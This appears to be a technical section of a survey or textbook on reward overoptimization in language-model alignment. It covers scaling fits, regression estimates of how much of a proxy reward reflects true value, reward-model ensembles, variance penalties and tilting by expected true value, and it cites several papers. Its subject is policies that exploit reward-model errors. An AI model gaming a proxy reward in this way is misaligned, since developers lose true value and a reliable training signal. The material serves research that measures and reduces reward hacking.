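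The fits clearly exclude growth proportional to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M, because over the range of M tested one is almost a linear function of the other (R² of about 0.998). Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, while log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The fits cover only the dependence on M, so they don't test the √KL part of the law.

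Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with exponential tilting by reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt. With noise-free labels, R² was 0.991, 0.989 and 0.970 for the three proxies, almost the same as with best-of-n. The selection method therefore made little difference to how the peak gain grew with the amount of data.

The theory fits the experiment less directly than the R² values suggest. Almost none of the responses to the 128 test prompts had appeared in a training comparison, so the theory, taken literally, would predict almost no gain. The proxies succeeded because they generalized from the training responses to similar ones, which the theory represents only through the constant p. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, so at M = 300,000 the data term in the upper bound is the smaller one only if p is below about 0.005.

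The theory also explains why the gold reward would plateau, but not why it would decline. In the theory, a response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the data, so the proxy gain equals the true gain on average. Loosening the KL limit adds policies to choose from, so the best one can't get worse. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy gives some high-scoring outputs higher scores than the data justify.

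## Estimating and raising the real share

In the independent Gaussian model, the real share depends only on how proxy reward and true value vary across the base policy's outputs, so developers can estimate it before training. They can also raise it by making the proxy less noisy, for example by averaging several reward models. However, averaging can't remove mistakes the models share.

### Regression on base-policy samples

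To estimate the share, developers draw outputs from the base policy and score each one twice, once with the proxy and once with a measure they trust, such as careful human ratings. They subtract each prompt's mean from both sets of scores, because tilting ignores differences between prompts. Then they fit a line that predicts the trusted score from the proxy score. Its slope estimates

Cov(V, U) / Var(U),

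which is the real share if the error is independent of true value and both are Gaussian. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4, the slope is 0.2 and its standard error is about 0.4/√n, so 400 rated outputs give the share to within about 0.02.

The real share is the slope from predicting the trusted score from the proxy score. The reverse regression gives a slope of 1 for any independent error, however large. Random noise in the ratings doesn't bias the correct slope, because that noise is unrelated to U. But if the raters and the proxy both overrate long answers, for example, the regression counts their shared error as true value.

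Multiplying the proxy by a constant a changes the effective β but not the share, because it scales the value and error parts of the proxy gain equally. The fitted slope changes from ρ² to ρ²/a. So if the proxy and the trusted measure use different units, the squared correlation still gives the share, and the slope gives the trusted points gained per proxy point. Rating noise lowers the squared correlation, and to correct for this, developers have to divide the squared correlation by the reliability of the ratings.

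### What the regression misses

A line fitted to base outputs mostly describes ordinary scores. In the earlier example, where V is 1 or −1 and the reward model makes errors only on bad outputs, the slope is 0.67, yet true value falls back to its base level at λ = 4. The warning sign is that every output scoring above 1 is bad, but these make up only 1.1% of the base policy's outputs. Developers can look for such a reversal by rating extra outputs from the top of the score range. Because this selects on U alone, the extra ratings give an unbiased estimate of the mean true value at those scores.

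They can also estimate the true gain at the β they plan to use, by reweighting the rated outputs:

true gain ≈ Σ Vᵢ exp(λUᵢ) / Σ exp(λUᵢ) − average of Vᵢ.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using this method to choose among candidate reward models without training a policy on any of them. Their printed estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, so the version here is derived from their theorem. Like any reweighting, the method needs roughly exp(KL) samples.

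How much does a correlation guarantee on its own? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and find the worst one. If the proxy reward rises by g of its standard deviations, true value rises by at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

of its own. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance under the base policy of the ratio of new to old probabilities. For a tilted Gaussian proxy, g = √(2 KL) and χ² = exp(2 KL) − 1. With ρ² = 0.5, the bound is positive only up to about 0.63 nats. Beyond that, the correlation is compatible with a loss, and the prediction of further gains rests entirely on the assumption of independent Gaussian errors.

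### Averaging several reward models

Suppose k reward models give the scores

Uᵢ = V + S + Eᵢ,

where S is an error that all the models share and each Eᵢ is individual to one model. If these terms are all independent, averaging the scores leaves S unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by k. The real share becomes

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(S) + Var(E)/k).

The table uses Var(V) = 1 and a total error variance of 1 for each model.

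| Models averaged | Share if all errors are individual | Share if half the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| limit | 1 | 0.67 |

At a fixed KL divergence, the true gain is proportional to the square root of the share. Averaging four models therefore raises the true gain by 26% if all errors are individual and by 11% if half the error variance is shared. At a fixed β, the true gain stays the same and the KL divergence falls.

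Disagreement among the models reveals only the individual errors. A mistake that they all make looks just like true value, so developers still need trusted ratings to find it. Let ρ² be the squared correlation of one model's scores with true value, and c the correlation between two models' scores, both within prompts. If the models are equally noisy, the share for k models is

ρ² / (c + (1 − c)/k),

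which tends to ρ²/c. In the last column of the table, ρ² is 0.5 and c is 0.75. Two reward models and one set of ratings are thus enough to predict whether a larger ensemble would be worth the cost.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related theorem that assumes bounded rewards rather than Gaussian ones and treats the reward models as independent draws from one training process. As the number of models k grows, the true value of the policy tilted by their average score converges to that of the policy tilted by the process's expected score, with an error of order 1/√k. The limiting policy is the ideal one only if the expected score equals the true reward. The error bound also contains a factor that can reach exp(2M/β)/β for rewards between −M and M. For M = 1 and β = 0.1 that is about five billion, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but its bound is too loose for choosing an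 ensemble size.

### Experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models. When they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the improvement reached about 75%.

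With the flipped labels, however, optimizing the plain average of the five scores still made the gold reward peak and then fall. The gold reward didn't fall when the objective was the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, as expected if all the models shared most of the remaining errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied where reward models' shared errors come from. They pretrained models with five different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. On ordinary test data the 25 were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining seeds picked a different best-of-16 output more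 than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model scored its choices higher than the others did. Much of the error therefore came from pretraining, and an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning can't average out that part.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better, but some errors remained. Policies trained for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality produced summaries that were too long, yet every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly.

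Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that preference data determine each reward model's scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt, which can differ between models. These constants have no effect on tilting by an average, but they make the median or minimum of several scores meaningless unless training fixes them.

### Subtracting the noise bonus

Coste and colleagues found that the variance among their five reward models almost tripled as they optimized the average score with PPO, even with clean labels. This is another warning sign, because it suggests that error variance differs between outputs and that the policy moved towards the noisier ones.

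Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much the disagreement between reward heads varies across answer pairs. They trained ten heads on one frozen language model, scored pairs of answers from 1 to 20, and computed the variance across heads of each pair's score difference. This variance averaged 2.37 on chat prompts but only 0.09 on reasoning prompts, where the median was 0.01. A minority of the reasoning pairs therefore accounted for most of the disagreement in that set.

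If errors are Gaussian and developers know each output's error variance s², they can cancel the bonus of exp(λ²s²/2) that tilting gives to noisy outputs. To do so, they tilt with the corrected score

U − λs²/2.

The weight of an output is then exp(λV) · exp(λX − λ²s²/2). Among outputs with the same true value and the same s², the second factor averages exactly 1, so the tilted distribution of V is the same as under a perfect reward at the same β, even if s² depends on V. In the example with V = ±1, the mean true value becomes tanh(λ) instead of tanh(λ − λ²/4). At λ = 4, the mean is 0.999 instead of 0, and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats instead of 4.

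The correction has to grow with λ. Coste and colleagues used a fixed penalty of c times the variance, which is exact at only one value of λ. Averaging k models reduces the variance of their individual errors to s²/k, so the right penalty is λ/(2k) times s². With five models and β = 0.01, the KL coefficient in many of their PPO runs, c should be 10. They also used c = 0.1 with PPO, which would be right for β = 1. Their policies may have stopped well short of the exact optimum, in which case a smaller penalty would have been enough.

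Underestimating the variance brings the problem back in a milder form. If developers use half the correct s² in the example, true value peaks at λ = 4 and returns to its base level at λ = 8, twice as far out as with no correction. Overestimating the variance can cause harm where there was none. Suppose the good outputs have noisy scores and the bad outputs have exact ones. Without correction, true value keeps rising as λ increases, but if developers use 1.5 times the correct s², it peaks at λ = 4 and then falls.

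Correcting with an s² estimated from a few models leaves part of the weight bonus in place, even if the estimates are right on average, because some noisy outputs will look reliable by chance. With five models, s² = 1 and Gaussian errors, the correction lowers the average bonus from a factor of 4.95 to 1.53 at λ = 4, but at λ = 9 a factor of about 130 remains. The correction also doesn't remove errors that the models share, because those don't show up as disagreement.

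### Dividing by the variance

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) instead use the variance to weight the KL penalty. They assume that each output's score is its true value plus independent Gaussian noise with known variance s². Their method multiplies each output's log-ratio in the KL penalty by its s², which penalizes changes to the probability of outputs with noisy scores more heavily. They want to reduce the risk that a policy trained on one noisy reward model turns out worse than the base policy.

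According to their theorem, the optimal policy is proportional to π0 exp(U/(βs²)). This can't be right, because adding a constant to every score would change the policy. Adding 10 would favour outputs with precise scores, and subtracting 10 would favour noisy ones. The proof divides the objective by s² inside the average, which alters the problem. The correct solution is

π0 exp((U − m)/(βs²) − 1),

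with m chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The 2024 paper's method has no such defect, because it subtracts a weighted average of the prompt's scores before dividing.

Dividing each score by its error variance helps because it stops a few noisy scores from dominating a small update. Take eight equally likely outputs, four good (V = 1) and four bad (V = −1). In each group, two outputs have an error variance of 1 and two have an error variance of 25. An update that changes each probability in proportion to the centred score lowers true value for 22% of reward models. Dividing the scores by their error variances first reduces this to 2%.

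In the 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method for every combination of language model and reward source. Variance-aware training made the runs more consistent. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward heads, it reduced the fraction of policies that did worse than the base policy from 29% with ordinary PPO to 5%. The average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods (0.34 with variance-aware training and 0.31 with ordinary PPO).

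Risk also fell in the other six combinations, from 48% to 41% in the smallest reduction and from 36% to 7% in the largest. These combinations are easier tests because their errors were constructed as random noise of known variance. A large language model gave each text a range of scores, training used a random draw from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. According to the paper, the method may correct too little or too much if the variances are poorly calibrated.

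The 2024 paper compares division with a fixed variance penalty. In simulations with 50 possible outputs and small updates, the risk was 16% with unmodified scores and 5.5% with division. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance gave 17%, and subtracting the full variance gave 29%. The penalties didn't help because, by the λs²/2 formula, the right correction for a very weak tilt is close to zero. A fixed penalty therefore mainly pushes the policy towards outputs with precise scores, whatever their value.

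Banerjee and colleagues then ran PPO with 20 reward models and a separate gold model. They measured risk as how often a policy ended up worse than the base policy, which doesn't show how much the successful policies gained. At the loosest limit on policy change, division lowered the risk from 64% to 5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 38% to 25% for a smaller Pythia model. The 0.1 penalty left both risks almost unchanged.

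### Tilting by expected true value

Both adjustments are attempts to extract more information about V from noisy scores. The general solution is to replace the scores by the expected true value given everything the developers can measure:

μ = E[V | U₁, …, U_k],

where the mean is over base outputs. Consider any policy that selects on these scores alone. Its mean true value equals its mean of μ, so maximizing E[V] − β · KL is the same as maximizing E[μ] − β · KL. By the original derivation, the best such policy is the base policy tilted by μ. This holds at every β and for any distribution for which the optimum exists.

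Developers can also use the formula to weight reward models of unequal accuracy. If Var(V) = 1 and two models have independent Gaussian errors of variance 1 and 4, a plain average of their scores has a real share of 0.44, below the 0.50 of the better model alone. For Gaussian variables, μ weights the scores in inverse proportion to their error variances. The weights here are 0.8 and 0.2, which raise the share to 0.56.

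If s² differs between outputs and is known, it counts as one more measurement. For a Gaussian V that is independent of s²,

μ = E[V] + (U − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + s²).

When the noise is much larger than the spread of true value, μ is the centred score divided by s², up to a constant factor, as in the variance-aware method. When the noise is small, the score hardly needs adjusting. Dividing by the variance gives a score with s² = 0.01 a hundred times the weight of one with s² = 1, whereas μ gives it only about twice the weight.

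Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, make the case for μ in terms of distance from the ideal policy. For any combined score g and a weak tilt, the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the one tilted by g is approximately

(λ²/2) · Var(V − g).

Fitting g to true rewards by least squares therefore brings the policy close to the ideal. The combination that minimizes the divergence differs slightly from μ, but using μ instead adds only a term of order λ⁴ to the divergence. No combination can predict V with a mean squared error below the average variance of V given the scores. Once a fit reaches that minimum, only a more informative proxy can reduce the error further.

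They tested the approach on image generation, using four proxies that need little compute and, as the true reward, a vision-language reward model that needs much more. For each pair of image class and prompt, they fitted a weighted sum of the proxies to 32 true scores. Across seven pairs, the average true reward of the generated images came within 1.27 points of the ideal policy's. The gap was 2.57 points with the best single proxy, 2.73 with equal weights and 7.51 with no steering.

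Equal weights, however, gave a slightly lower estimated KL divergence from the ideal policy than the fitted weights did (0.436 nats compared with 0.466). The theory covers only weak tilts, but these experiments used λ = 1. With only 32 rated images per fit, the fitted weights also rely on ordinary outputs to predict the value of exceptional ones.
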